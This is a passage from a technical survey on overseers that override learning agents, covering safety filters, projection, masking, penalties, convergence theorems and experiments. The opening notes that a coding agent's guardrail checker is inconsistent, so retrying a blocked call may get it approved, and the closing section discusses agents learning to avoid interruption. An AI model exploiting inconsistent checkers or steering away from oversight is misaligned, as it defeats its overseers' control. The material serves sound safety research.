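Claude Code's starting figure here is 67% instead of 54% because its checker is inconsistent. In three rounds on the same 24 forbidden actions, the checker approved 13, 10 and 16. An agent that repeats a blocked call unchanged may therefore get it approved.

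Using a stronger model as the checker didn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's checker a more capable model, it approved 1 forbidden action instead of 10. But the new model refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On another set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Adding the rules also changed what the agents proposed. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the rules in the request, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

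## How overrides change what the learner learns

A learning agent records the state, action, reward and next state at each step, and updates its policy from these records. For an overridden step, the designer has to decide whether to record the action the agent proposed or the one that was executed.

### Four ways to record an override

Suppose an agent driving behind a lorry proposes to overtake, but another car is in the way. The overseer brakes instead, which earns a reward of 1. Krasowski and colleagues describe four ways to record this step:

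| Option | What the agent stores |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | overtake, reward 1 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | overtake, reward 1 minus a penalty |
| Executed action | brake, reward 1 |
| Both | overtake, reward 1 minus a penalty; and brake, reward 1 |

One survey covers 17 general methods that replace or project unsafe actions. Six recorded the proposed action with a penalty, five recorded the proposed action alone, and two recorded the executed action alone. None recorded both actions, and the survey doesn't assign an option to the other four methods.

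An on-policy algorithm makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than usual. The calculation assumes that the current policy chose the recorded actions. Suppose the agent proposes overtaking 80% of the time, braking 10% and moving left 10%, and moving left earns 1.5. The overseer replaces every attempt to overtake with braking, so the car brakes 90% of the time. The table shows the average change to each action's logit, before the algorithm multiplies it by the learning rate.

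| Recorded action | Overtake | Brake | Move left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | −0.04 | −0.005 | +0.045 |
| Executed | −0.84 | +0.795 | +0.045 |
| Executed, after subtracting the average reward | 0 | −0.045 | +0.045 |

If the update uses the proposed action, it favours moving left, the best option. If it uses the executed action, it favours braking far more, only because the overseer brakes so often. Many algorithms subtract the average reward first, which removes most of this error. But the update then leaves overtaking exactly as likely as before, although overtaking earns less than moving left.

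An off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning can learn from the executed action without this bias, but it then never learns anything about overtaking. If its initial estimate for overtaking is 2, it stays at 2, and the agent keeps proposing to overtake whenever it isn't exploring. A designer can prevent this by letting the agent choose only among safe actions, as masking does.

If the algorithm records the proposed action instead, the estimate for overtaking falls to 1, the value of the braking that replaces it. This estimate is correct while the overseer is present. A penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 0.5, so the agent prefers braking. Recording both actions teaches an off-policy algorithm about both from a single step, but for an on-policy algorithm the second record brings back the bias towards braking.

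In principle, an agent can avoid the penalty by proposing the action the overseer would have executed, as long as the overseer lets that action through. But agents explore by adding random variation to their actions. If the best braking level is 0.47, right at the edge of the safe range, an agent that aims for 0.47 will land below it about half the time and be penalized. It therefore learns to brake harder than necessary.

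When a mask rescales continuous actions, the agent's original output must be recorded. Under the rescaling described earlier, an output of 0.6 becomes braking at 0.79. If the agent recorded 0.79 as its output, it would credit the result of braking at 0.79 to an output that produces braking at 0.89.

### Part of the environment or part of the policy

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare two formal views of an overseer that projects unsafe actions. They study actor-critic algorithms, which train two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates values used to improve it.

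- In the environment view, the agent's action is its proposal, and the overseer is part of the world. The critic estimates the value of proposals, and the learning algorithm needs no changes.
- In the policy view, the overseer is the last stage of the policy, so the agent's action is the executed one. The critic estimates the value of executed actions, and the algorithm has to work out how a change in the proposal would change the result of the projection.

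The projection, which replaces each proposed action with the nearest safe one, can be treated as part of the agent or part of the environment. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best possible return from each state is the same in both views. This is the only difference between them, since in both the state leads to a proposal, the proposal to an executed action, and the executed action to a reward and the next state. The proof assumes that the set of safe actions is convex, so that every proposal has exactly one nearest safe action.

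This result concerns the best policy, which a learning algorithm may never find. Whether learning is also the same under both views depends on whether the policy is stochastic (it draws its actions at random) or deterministic (it always proposes the same action in a given state).

Under the policy view, the usual formula for the policy gradient doesn't apply to stochastic policies, because projection sends many different proposals to the same point on the edge of the safe set, which gives that point a positive probability of its own. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, prove that the gradient is correct if the algorithm combines the log-probability of the proposed action with the advantage of the executed one. The advantage is how much more return an action brings than the policy's average in that state.

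An ordinary on-policy algorithm does this automatically if it records the proposed actions and has a critic that estimates only state values. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, for such algorithms, both views lead to identical updates throughout training. In their tests with A2C, one such algorithm, the two views produced exactly the same returns.

### When the projection hides the way to improve

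The two views differ for deterministic policies. In the earlier example of two motors sharing a 6-kilowatt supply, projection changes the proposed speeds from (3, 4) to (2, 2).

Suppose (3, 4) would be the ideal pair of speeds without the power limit, and that an error in the second motor's speed is four times as bad as the same error in the first. The loss at speeds x and y is then (x − 3)² + 4(y − 4)². The nearest safe action, (2, 2), has a loss of 17, but (0.5, 2.75) is a better safe action because it also draws exactly 6 kilowatts and has a loss of only 12.5.

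Gros and colleagues show that this can happen whenever an agent uses Q-learning to pick its best action and an overseer then projects that action onto the safe set. They recommend skipping the projection and choosing the safe action with the highest estimated value. This is the continuous version of taking the agent's highest-ranked safe choice. It requires accurate values only for safe actions, which are the ones the agent gets to try.

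A deterministic policy can instead learn to make proposals whose projections are good. At (2, 2), the value rises at a rate of 2 per unit of the first motor's speed and 16 per unit of the second's. These rates form the slope q = (2, 16), which suggests running both motors faster. But the power limit doesn't allow that, and the projection would cancel part of any such change. For a limit of the form g · x ≤ b, the correction of Gros and colleagues removes that part:

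corrected slope = q − ((g · q) / (g · g)) · g

With g = (1, 2) as before, this gives (−4.8, 2.4), so the agent should slow the first motor and speed up the second. This is the direction from (2, 2) to (0.5, 2.75). Without the correction, the estimated gradient is generally biased.

The corrected slope always runs parallel to the limit, so it never moves an unsafe proposal closer to the safe set. If the best speeds were (1, 1), well inside the limit, the agent would keep proposing unsafe speeds, and the projection would keep moving them to the edge. Where several limits meet at a corner of the safe set, the corrected slope loses even more directions.

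When the action is a single number, an override leaves the agent no direction to learn from. Suppose the car 10 metres from a wall should brake at 0.6, but the agent proposes 0.2 and the overseer brakes at 0.47 instead. The overseer would also brake at 0.47 if the agent proposed 0.19 or 0.21, so the corrected slope is zero and the agent learns nothing about this state from the step.

### Action aliasing

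The braking example is a case of action aliasing. In the policy view, aliasing appears as rank deficiency in the Jacobian of the projection, the matrix that describes how each part of the executed action responds to each part of the proposal. Rank deficiency means that some changes to the proposal have no effect on the executed action.

In the environment view, aliasing affects the critic instead. Proposals with the same projection earn the same return, so an accurate critic gives them the same value. Markgraf and colleagues call this a "flat-lining critic". Its estimates have no slope towards the safe set, so the agent can't use them to move its proposals back towards that set.

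A simulated drone in a single state illustrates this, with 50 updates to a deterministic policy. Without an overseer, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. In the environment view, the policy's proposals stayed outside the safe set, and projecting the final one onto the set did not give the best safe action. In the policy view, the policy made no progress perpendicular to the edge of the safe set.

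Markgraf and colleagues expect aliasing to do less harm in the environment view than in the policy view. A real critic is never perfectly accurate, and its errors may leave a gradient that helps the agent escape aliasing. In the policy view, the Jacobian always removes the gradient in the same directions.

There are three main remedies:

- A distance penalty subtracts w‖a − ã‖² from the reward after each override. In the braking example with w = 1, proposing 0.2 costs 0.073 and proposing 0.3 costs 0.029, so the critic now has a slope towards the safe range. This remedy belongs to the environment view.
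- An extra loss, for the policy view, leaves the reward alone and adds the same squared distance directly to the quantity that the policy minimises. It ignores later steps, and it pulls proposals only as far as the edge of the safe set.
- A penalty critic, which Markgraf and colleagues propose for the policy view, is a second critic that estimates the discounted sum of all future distance penalties. The policy then learns from both critics. In the drone illustration, it reached the interior of the safe set.

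### Results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues compared these methods in four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a drone, finding a robot's shortest route around obstacles, and controlling a building's battery and heat pump. The table shows average returns for TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy. For each remedy, it gives the best result from four values of w.

| Task | Environment view | With distance penalty | Policy view | With extra loss | With penalty critic |
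|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, the environment view did clearly better than the policy view in every task except the pendulum, where the two were close. Several training runs in the policy view never settled on a good policy. Both remedies for the policy view helped in all four tasks, and in statistical tests at least one of them matched or beat the environment view with a penalty in each task. But choosing the best of four weights favours the remedies over the unmodified methods, and returns varied widely within each condition.

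The penalty critic did better in the balancing and building tasks, where the best action often lies inside the safe set. The extra loss did better in the navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to the obstacles and the best safe action is usually on the edge of that set.

The policy view takes longer to train because the algorithm has to differentiate through an optimisation problem. Training took about 3.6 times as long as in the environment view for navigation, 6 times for the pendulum and 12 times for the drone and the building. Markgraf and colleagues consider the unmodified environment view a strong baseline, particularly where a good penalty weight is hard to find.

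The penalty weight can matter more than the choice of view. With TD3 and a weight of 2, the pendulum agent was never overridden in the final tests, but its return fell from −11.5 to −45.5. With A2C, a weight of 0.5 raised the pendulum return from −177 to −25, while a weight of 2 raised it only to −156. In the navigation task, A2C with a weight of 1 was overridden more often, although the penalty is meant to reduce overrides. Overrides rose from 57 to 100 per test run, and the return fell from −19.5 to −50.2.

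### A filter that costs nothing in the long run

These results might suggest that overrides inevitably limit what an agent can learn. Oh and colleagues prove that this isn't so for a least-restrictive filter. Their theorem has three parts:

1. If training starts in the safe set, the system stays there, whatever the agent proposes.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges with the filter in place.
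3. If the agent's return with the filter is within ε of the best possible, then the agent and filter together are within ε of the best policy that never risks a failure.

The first two parts follow from the definition of the filter and from the fact that agent and filter together still form a Markov decision process. For the third, Oh and colleagues compare two ways of calculating the best possible value of a state. With the filter φ, the agent can propose anything, but φ(s, a) runs. Without it, the agent may choose only safe actions. The two calculations agree:

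max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ] = max over safe ã of [ r(s, ã) + γ E V(s′) ]

The left side can't be larger, because φ(s, a) is always a safe action. It can't be smaller either, because the agent can propose the best safe action, and the filter won't change it. Applying this calculation repeatedly leads to a single set of values, because the discount factor shrinks any differences each time. The best values are therefore the same with the filter as when the agent may choose only safe actions.

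In the earlier lane example, the fallback, projection and ranked choice gave the untrained agent very different expected values. With training, the agent can learn to propose the best safe lane every time, which is worth 6 in all three cases. The choice of substitute therefore affects how well the agent does while it is learning, but not the best it can do.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods. In one task, a small car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or leaving a square area. In the other, it had to drive fast along a circle without crossing the walls of a square around it.

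They compared two filters with the same learned fallback policy. The simulation filter worked like Bastani's check and simulated up to 100 steps ahead. The value filter used a neural network's estimate of safety. They also tested two methods without filters. SAC, a standard algorithm, was run in a version where each collision ended the attempt. CPO is designed to keep expected violations within a set limit. They trained each method five times.

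The simulation filter allowed no violations in either task. The value filter's estimates contained errors, so it allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered method. With both filters, the final returns matched or exceeded those of SAC and CPO.

On the circle task, the agent with the simulation filter learned fastest and ended with the highest return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter prevented a lot of wasted exploration, because driving fast near the walls leads to many collisions. The benefit was smaller on the goal task, where the direct route often avoids the obstacles anyway.

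The violation counts cover only the task policy's training. The safety policy behind both filters needed 2 million training steps in the simulator, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the task. The extra training may be worthwhile if many agents can use the same filter, or if a good simulator can keep the early mistakes away from physical machines. But it means the experiment doesn't show how to learn a task from scratch without any failures.

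### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes a filter that blocks every unsafe action and no safe ones. If the filter lets some unsafe actions through, safety is no longer guaranteed. If it blocks some safe ones, as the stricter speed limit did in the earlier car example, the agent can only learn the best policy the filter allows, however long it trains. The experiments used approximate filters, so their results support the theorem's conclusion without testing it exactly.

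The filter must also stay the same over time. If engineers improve it during training, old records describe overrides that would no longer happen. A human overseer who becomes less attentive over a long shift also changes the agent's environment. In some designs, the fallback keeps control for several steps, so the action executed depends on whether the fallback was already in control. The theorem applies to these designs only if the state includes that information.

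The theorem also requires the filter to remain in place after training. In the lane example with ranked choice, proposing a blocked lane is worth as much as proposing the best safe lane. An agent that always proposes the blocked lane is therefore optimal according to the theorem, but it would crash without the filter.

The theorem doesn't cover how long learning takes, which Oh and colleagues leave for future work. It also applies only to algorithms that are guaranteed to converge under conditions such as sufficient exploration, and deep learning algorithms usually have no such guarantee. In the drone task of Markgraf and colleagues, the average return with the same overseer ranged from about −66 to −43, depending on the view and the remedy. Even if the filter doesn't limit the best possible return, action aliasing can stop an agent from reaching it.

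### Ending the episode at an override

In all the methods so far, the agent keeps learning from what happens after an override. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) instead treats the override as the end of the agent's attempt. Its method, SAILR, is meant to produce an agent that is safe without the overseer.

When the overseer rejects an action the agent proposes, a backup policy takes over and brings the real system to safety. But the agent's record ends with the rejected action, a reward of −1 and a final state in which it can earn nothing more. If a car's agent proposes coasting towards a wall, it learns that coasting ended the drive, even though the backup policy braked. The agent therefore doesn't attribute the effects of the substitute action to the one it proposed. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn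 from these records.

The overseer decides by comparing risks. Let Q̄(s, a) be the estimated probability of eventual failure after action a if the backup policy takes over from there, with later failures counting for less. The overseer rejects the action if

Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, backup) > η

where η is a small threshold. For example, if coasting has a 30% risk and the backup's action has a 2% risk, the difference is 28 percentage points and the overseer steps in. If both have a 90% risk, it doesn't, because the backup policy wouldn't help. A rule that rejected every action with a risk above 5% would override everything in such a state, so the agent could never discover a better way out.

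Wagener and colleagues prove two limits on how the trained agent behaves once the overseer is gone. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the trained agent is within ε of the best return achievable in the altered task, where overrides end the attempt. For any other policy π\*, such as the best safe one,

return lost compared with π\* ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε

probability of failure ≤ estimated risk of the backup policy + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

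Here P is the probability that the overseer would have overridden π\* at some point, and σ allows for errors in the risk estimates. Both probabilities give less weight to later steps.

The guarantee limits how much return the agent can lose when a filter is too strict. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the overseer would have overridden the best safe policy in 1% of cases, the agent loses at most 2 points plus ε. If it would have done so in half of cases, the limit is 100 points, so the guarantee doesn't rule out losing the entire return.

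The limit on failures is harder to use. Even with perfect risk estimates, a threshold of 0.001 raises it by 10 percentage points. ε is also added in full, so keeping its contribution below 5 percentage points requires an agent whose return is within 0.05 points of the best, on a scale that goes up to 100. A deep learning algorithm would rarely come with a guarantee that precise.

The method also requires the overseer to accept at least one action in every state where it might reject an action. Otherwise, an agent might reach a state where it can't avoid the penalty. The optimal policy could then be to collect as much reward as possible on the way there and incur the penalty.

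This condition seems to have mattered in the experiments. In one task, a simulated two-legged robot called a half-cheetah had to run fast while keeping one part of its body within a height range. Wagener and colleagues tried a simple rule that predicted the height one step ahead and another that planned several steps ahead. The simple rule prevented every violation during training, but the agent was consistently unsafe once the overseer was gone. They think this rule probably left some states with no acceptable action. The agent trained with the planning rule remained safe without the overseer.

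A clean safety record during training therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned to be safe. Overall, SAILR caused far fewer violations during training than the standard methods it was compared with, and its half-cheetah agents did about as well as those trained with CPO.

### Learning from human takeovers

SAILR still needs a reward for the task, which can be hard to write down. *RLIF* (2023) describes a way to learn without a task reward when a person supervises the agent and sometimes takes over. The agent gets its reward from the person's decisions about when to intervene. For instance, a step could score −1 if the person takes over and 0 otherwise.

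Because reinforcement learning takes later rewards into account, the agent can also learn from the actions that led to a takeover. For example, a driver might grab the wheel only after the car starts drifting out of its lane, but the agent can still learn to avoid the steering that caused the drift.

Ordinary imitation learning trains the agent to copy what the person does after taking over, which corresponds to recording the executed action. This works well only if the person is good at the task. A nervous driver may brake much too hard but still recognise when something is going wrong. *RLIF* learns from that judgement, so the person doesn't have to be an expert.

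The records mix actions from the agent and the person, so the learning algorithm must handle both. *RLIF* used an existing algorithm, RLPD, unmodified. The reward also depends on the person's habits. If they intervene late, or stop noticing mistakes after several hours, the agent receives a higher reward for the same behaviour.

Learning this way also means letting a partly trained agent act in the real world, which many people use imitation learning to avoid. A safety driver reduces the danger, but *RLIF* leaves safe exploration under such supervision to future research.

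## Experiments that compare override designs

Few experiments compare override designs directly. The two broadest comparisons, by Krasowski et al. and Hamilton et al., used small simulated control tasks, and later studies contradict some of their findings.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues used two tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a simulated drone hovering at a fixed point. The drone moved only in a vertical plane, so six numbers described its state and two described its action. Every design used the same precomputed set of safe states.

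They trained agents with five algorithm variants, ten times each. The variants were TD3, SAC, DQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning), and two versions of PPO (a popular on-policy algorithm), one with continuous actions and one with a fixed list of actions. In the main comparison, the replacement design executed a random safe action instead of using a fallback policy.

All the designs prevented every violation. On the pendulum, most agents ended up with nearly the same reward and almost no overrides, so the drone task is more useful for comparing the designs. The table shows results for trained drone agents that had recorded their proposed actions without a penalty. Rewards closer to zero are better.

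| Algorithm | Reward, random replacement | Reward, projection | Override rate, random replacement | Override rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.31 | 23% | 47% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | −0.34 | 2% | 46% |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | 12% | 26% |
| SAC | −0.15 | −0.20 | 5% | 52% |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0% | 12% |
| Average | −0.18 | −0.24 | 8% | 37% |

Random replacement earned more reward than projection with four of the five variants and needed fewer overrides with all five. Masking was the best of the three designs with TD3 (−0.16) but the worst with continuous PPO (−0.43) and DQN (−0.15).

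Krasowski and colleagues also report that replacement relied on the overseer less than masking did, but they measured reliance differently for the two methods. For masking, they compared the average size of the safe action set during a run with its size when the drone hovers at its target.

Projection may have done poorly because it leaves the system at the edge of what is safe. Krasowski and colleagues noticed that the set of safe actions was often smaller after a projected action, so a few unsafe proposals in a row left the agent with very few safe actions to choose from. The braking car had the same problem when its first projected action used up the whole safety margin. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues suggest projecting to a point some distance inside the safe set and learning that distance from experience.

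With no penalty, a fixed fallback gave a worse reward than random replacement for discrete PPO (−0.34), TD3 (−0.26) and SAC (−0.21), but a better one for continuous PPO (−0.27). In an energy management study by Ceusters and colleagues, which Krasowski and colleagues cite, however, a fallback did better than random safe actions.

Subtracting a constant penalty after each override helped on average. With projection, the override rate fell from 37% to 24% and the reward rose from −0.24 to −0.21. With random replacement, the rate fell from 8% to 6% and the reward rose from −0.18 to −0.16. Recording the executed action worked poorly for PPO, as the bias described in the previous section would suggest. With random replacement, the overseer ended up overriding these PPO agents on more than 80% of steps.

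### Removing the overseer after training

Krasowski and colleagues kept the overseer in place when they tested their agents. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents and tested each one with and without the overseer. Their tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and must get within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. A speed limit falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres.

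They compared a fallback policy with a minimal-change filter, which is projection with barrier constraints. Each design had one version that used a precomputed safe set and one that relied on simulating a backup controller. Hamilton and colleagues trained agents with PPO and SAC in five ways:

- without an overseer
- without an overseer, but with a penalty for breaking a safety limit
- with an overseer and no penalty
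- with an overseer and a penalty for each override
- with an overseer, recording the executed action

The table shows how often PPO agents trained with an overseer docked successfully, first with the overseer and then without it. It also gives the average number of steps per run on which the agents broke a safety limit without the overseer.

| Overseer in training | Override penalty | Success in 2D | Unsafe steps in 2D | Success in 3D | Unsafe steps in 3D |
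|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback, precomputed | no | 85% → 83% | 155 | 60% → 55% | 134 |
| Fallback, precomputed | yes | 88% → 89% | 1 | 94% → 93% | 1 |
| Fallback, simulated | no | 92% → 34% | 148 | 50% → 44% | 152 |
| Fallback, simulated | yes | 73% → 46% | 148 | 89% → 92% | 1 |
| Minimal change, precomputed | no | 96% → 23% | 127 | 68% → 54% | 133 |
| Minimal change, precomputed | yes | 93% → 80% | 153 | 89% → 89% | 6 |
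| Minimal change, simulated | no | 96% → 19% | 115 | 3% → 0% | 90 |
| Minimal change, simulated | yes | 95% → 77% | 156 | 3% → 0% | 78 |

A high success rate can hide an agent's dependence on the overseer. In 2D, agents trained with the precomputed fallback and no penalty docked almost as often without the overseer as with it, but without it they broke a safety limit on about two-thirds of their steps. Agents trained with the same overseer and a penalty were nearly always safe without it, even though the penalty was only 0.001 per overridden step, compared with a reward of 1 for docking.

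Even within the same condition, some agents became dependent and others didn't, although they differed only in their random seed.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the precomputed fallback is the best overseer for training, because they judge agents by their performance without the overseer. If the overseer will stay in place after training, the 2D results favour minimal change. With a penalty, agents under minimal change docked in 93% to 95% of runs, compared with 73% to 88% under the fallback.

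### Late overrides and varied experience

Hamilton and colleagues attribute the fallback's advantage to the experience the agent collects. The fallback takes over abruptly at the last moment. Until then, the agent makes its own choices, including near the boundary, and collects varied records. The minimal-change filter makes many small corrections that steer the agent away from the boundary, so more of the records are near-duplicates and the agent's value estimates are less accurate. The action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues describe could make this worse.

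This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the two designs also intervene at different times. Agents trained without an overseer but penalised for breaking limits were almost always safe in 2D, with about one unsafe step per run. When these agents were tested with the precomputed overseers, the fallback overrode them about once per run and the minimal-change filter about 135 times. If the fallback had taken over as early as the filter, it might have limited exploration as much.

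Two other results call for caution:

- In 3D, the simulated minimal-change filter overrode every step, even for agents that docked in 80% of runs without it. With the filter on, they docked in 3%. The filter was either faulty or far too strict, so its 3D results say little about minimal change in general.
- The agents trained without an overseer but with a penalty should have been unaffected by which overseer the researchers were studying. Even so, their 2D success rate without an overseer ranged from 68% to 93% across the four sets of experiments. Differences of 20 percentage points between designs could therefore be chance.

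The type of check may also matter. With a penalty in 2D, agents trained with the precomputed fallback kept their success rate when it was removed, while those trained with the simulated one did not. But on the goal task of Oh and colleagues, filters with the same fallback but different checks led to nearly identical returns. Oh and colleagues measured those returns with the filters still on, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

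Recording the executed action again worked badly for PPO. Agents trained this way docked in at most 3% of runs. On the pendulum, they stayed within the limits for all 200 steps with the overseer but for an average of only 65 without it.

Across all the tasks, training without an overseer and penalising violations most reliably produced agents that were safe on their own. That is an option in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but not for a spacecraft already in orbit.

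### Training a real drone's controller with a filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested whether an agent should train with the filter it will later use. They trained PPO agents to fly a small drone in a figure eight that extended slightly beyond the drone's permitted area. The overseer was a predictive safety filter, which chooses the nearest action that still leaves a safe plan.

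Training differed from the usual procedure in three ways. The filter corrected actions during training, the reward fell by α times the squared size of each correction, and every run began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter | Unsafe steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
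| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.2% |

With a small penalty, the agents became so dependent on the filter that their return collapsed when the researchers removed it. Increasing α from 1 to 10 eliminated this loss in exchange for a drop of only 3 points, but every type of agent still broke some limits without the filter.

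Agents trained with all three changes reached a return of 200 in 40% as many steps as agents trained the ordinary way. But each step took five times as long to compute, so reaching that return took about twice as much computing time. In the more detailed simulator used to prepare for real flights, the filter added only about 15% to the computing time of each step. Needing fewer steps matters most when each step is slow or expensive, as on a real machine.

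The filter explains only part of the faster learning, because the safe starting states also helped considerably. Hamilton and colleagues criticise comparisons that give only the safe agents easier starts. When they tried to replicate earlier studies and corrected for this and similar inconsistencies, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did test their three changes separately, but the speed-up above comes from using all three together.

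They also flew the trained controllers on a real drone, five times each, with the filter on. Out of a possible 375, the average return was 264 after ordinary training, 312 after training with a penalty of 1 per violation, and 316 after training with the filter and α = 1. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require a filter during training. The filter's main benefit was fewer unsafe steps in training, 6% compared with 14%. However, the controller trained with the filter flew the drone less smoothly than the one trained with the violation penalty.

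### When an override penalty backfires

In the experiments so far, a moderate override penalty mostly helped. Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids*. Their agents controlled a simulated power system for a remote village, with a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators. The simulation used a year of real wind and demand data.

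Starting or stopping a generator takes several minutes, so a poor command can cause a power shortage later. The shield simulates nine minutes ahead, including a worst case in which demand rises and wind falls as fast as they ever have. If a command might lead to a shortage, the shield replaces it with the most similar command from which the system can recover.

Nekoei and colleagues trained SAC agents with ten random seeds and tested them on 100 simulated days. Agents trained with this shield and no penalty did best. Agents penalised for overrides kept the generators on longer, which made overrides less likely. Agents trained without the shield and penalised for shortages also kept the generators on longer. The shielded agents used 24% less fuel than a rule currently used in industry, with similar battery wear. Random commands performed poorly under the same shield, so the savings came from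 what the agents had learned.

The disagreement probably comes from the tasks. Krasowski and colleagues' drone could avoid overrides by hovering steadily, which was also its goal. In the power system, the easiest way to avoid overrides is to burn more fuel. The size of the penalty also matters. For the figure-of-eight drone, raising the penalty weight α from 1 to 100 reduced the return with the filter from 214 to 202. Nekoei and colleagues kept their shield on during the comparison, so a penalty that reduced dependence on the shield couldn't improve their results.

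### On-policy or off-policy learning

Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO, an on-policy algorithm, benefited more from an overseer than SAC, an off-policy one. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite in *Learning When to Act*. Their agents were meant to keep a system stable while acting as rarely as possible, and chose both an action and how long to wait before acting again. If the overseer predicted that the system would leave a safe range, a simple fallback controller took over and acted at the shortest interval.

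On a pendulum, DQN learned to wait 0.397 seconds on average, while PPO's best average was about 0.09 seconds. PPO either settled on the shortest interval or kept triggering the overseer. The trained SAC agents caused no overrides on any of the three smaller tasks. In a separate test, removing the overseer shortened the average wait by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, so the overseer helped the agents that did learn.

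Different rewards could explain the disagreement. Haroon and colleagues subtracted 100 points for an override, while a perfect step earned at most 18. They suggest that algorithms replaying old records handle large, rare penalties better. In the docking tasks, the override penalty was tiny, and the designers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind. SAC rarely docked in those tasks, either with any of the override designs or without an overseer. Neither study shows that one type of algorithm generally learns better with overrides.

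### The designs side by side

The docking figures below are for PPO agents trained with an override penalty and exclude the 3D filter that overrode every step. The hovering figures are for agents trained without a penalty.

| Design | Task performance | Override rate | Sample efficiency | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback policy | Docked in 73–94% of runs (Hamilton and colleagues) | 0–18% when docking | Return rose sooner than with minimal change | None in three of four docking settings; success fell from 73% to 46% in the other |
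| Random safe action | Best average when hovering, −0.18 (Krasowski and colleagues) | 8% when hovering | As fast as no overseer, or faster | Not tested |
| Projection or minimal change | −0.24 when hovering; docked in 89–95% of runs | 37% when hovering, 10–41% when docking | Early success in docking, but return rose slowly; 2.5 times fewer steps than no filter for the figure-of-eight drone (Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues) | Success fell by 14–18 points in 2D docking and not at all in 3D; the drone's return collapsed when the penalty was small |
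| Masking | Best or worst when hovering, depending on the algorithm | Not comparable | Much faster than penalties in the games of Huang and Ontañón | Return fell from 45.6 to −0.9 in the game Craftax (Zabounidis and colleagues) |

None of these benchmarks includes ranked alternatives or resampling.

### How far the results carry over

Most of the control tasks had between two and twelve state variables, and the overseers had good models of how the systems moved. Krasowski and colleagues think their results are likely to transfer, because engineers often reduce a complex machine to a simpler model and treat the differences as disturbances. That is a good reason to expect the safety check to transfer, but the agent still has to learn in the full system. Their method for finding safe actions also requires too much computation for systems with many variables.

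Hamilton and colleagues chose tasks of increasing complexity because they reasoned that a trend that held across all of them would probably continue in more complex tasks. Some trends didn't hold across the tasks they chose. For example, with a simulated fallback and a penalty, agents depended on the overseer in 2D docking but not in 3D.

The hovering and docking tasks also leave out two situations that are hard for particular designs. One is an obstacle that splits the safe actions into two separate ranges, which is hard for projection. The other is a narrow gap, like those in the rotating walls of Banerjee and colleagues, which is hard for a fixed fallback. Different tasks could easily change the ranking.

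Dependence seems the finding most likely to carry over to language model agents, since it appeared with a fallback, minimal-change filters and a mask, in tasks as different as docking and a video game. The guardrail trials described earlier can't show how strongly dependence affects language model agents, because the agents in those trials had not trained with a guardrail.

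## Incentives that overridden agents acquire

In the experiments so far, the overseer checked the agent in every state. In practice, oversight often covers some situations better than others. An agent that loses reward when it is overridden may learn to prefer situations where overrides are rare.

### When an interruption teaches the wrong lesson

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or carry boxes in from outside. Sorting earns a reward of 0.6, and carrying in a box earns 1 because it is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so the robot earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and a robot that maximises its reward stays inside and sorts boxes.

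The designers didn't want this, because the rain doesn't affect which job matters more. Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, describes the aim as agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions".

In the formal definition, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy π with an interruption policy π_INT, such as standing still. Let I(s), between 0 and 1, express whether the agent should stop following its own policy in state s, and let θ cap the chance of an interruption. Both are part of the agent. They don't describe how often a person presses the stop button, but how likely the agent is to respond once someone has. The agent's behaviour is then a mixture:

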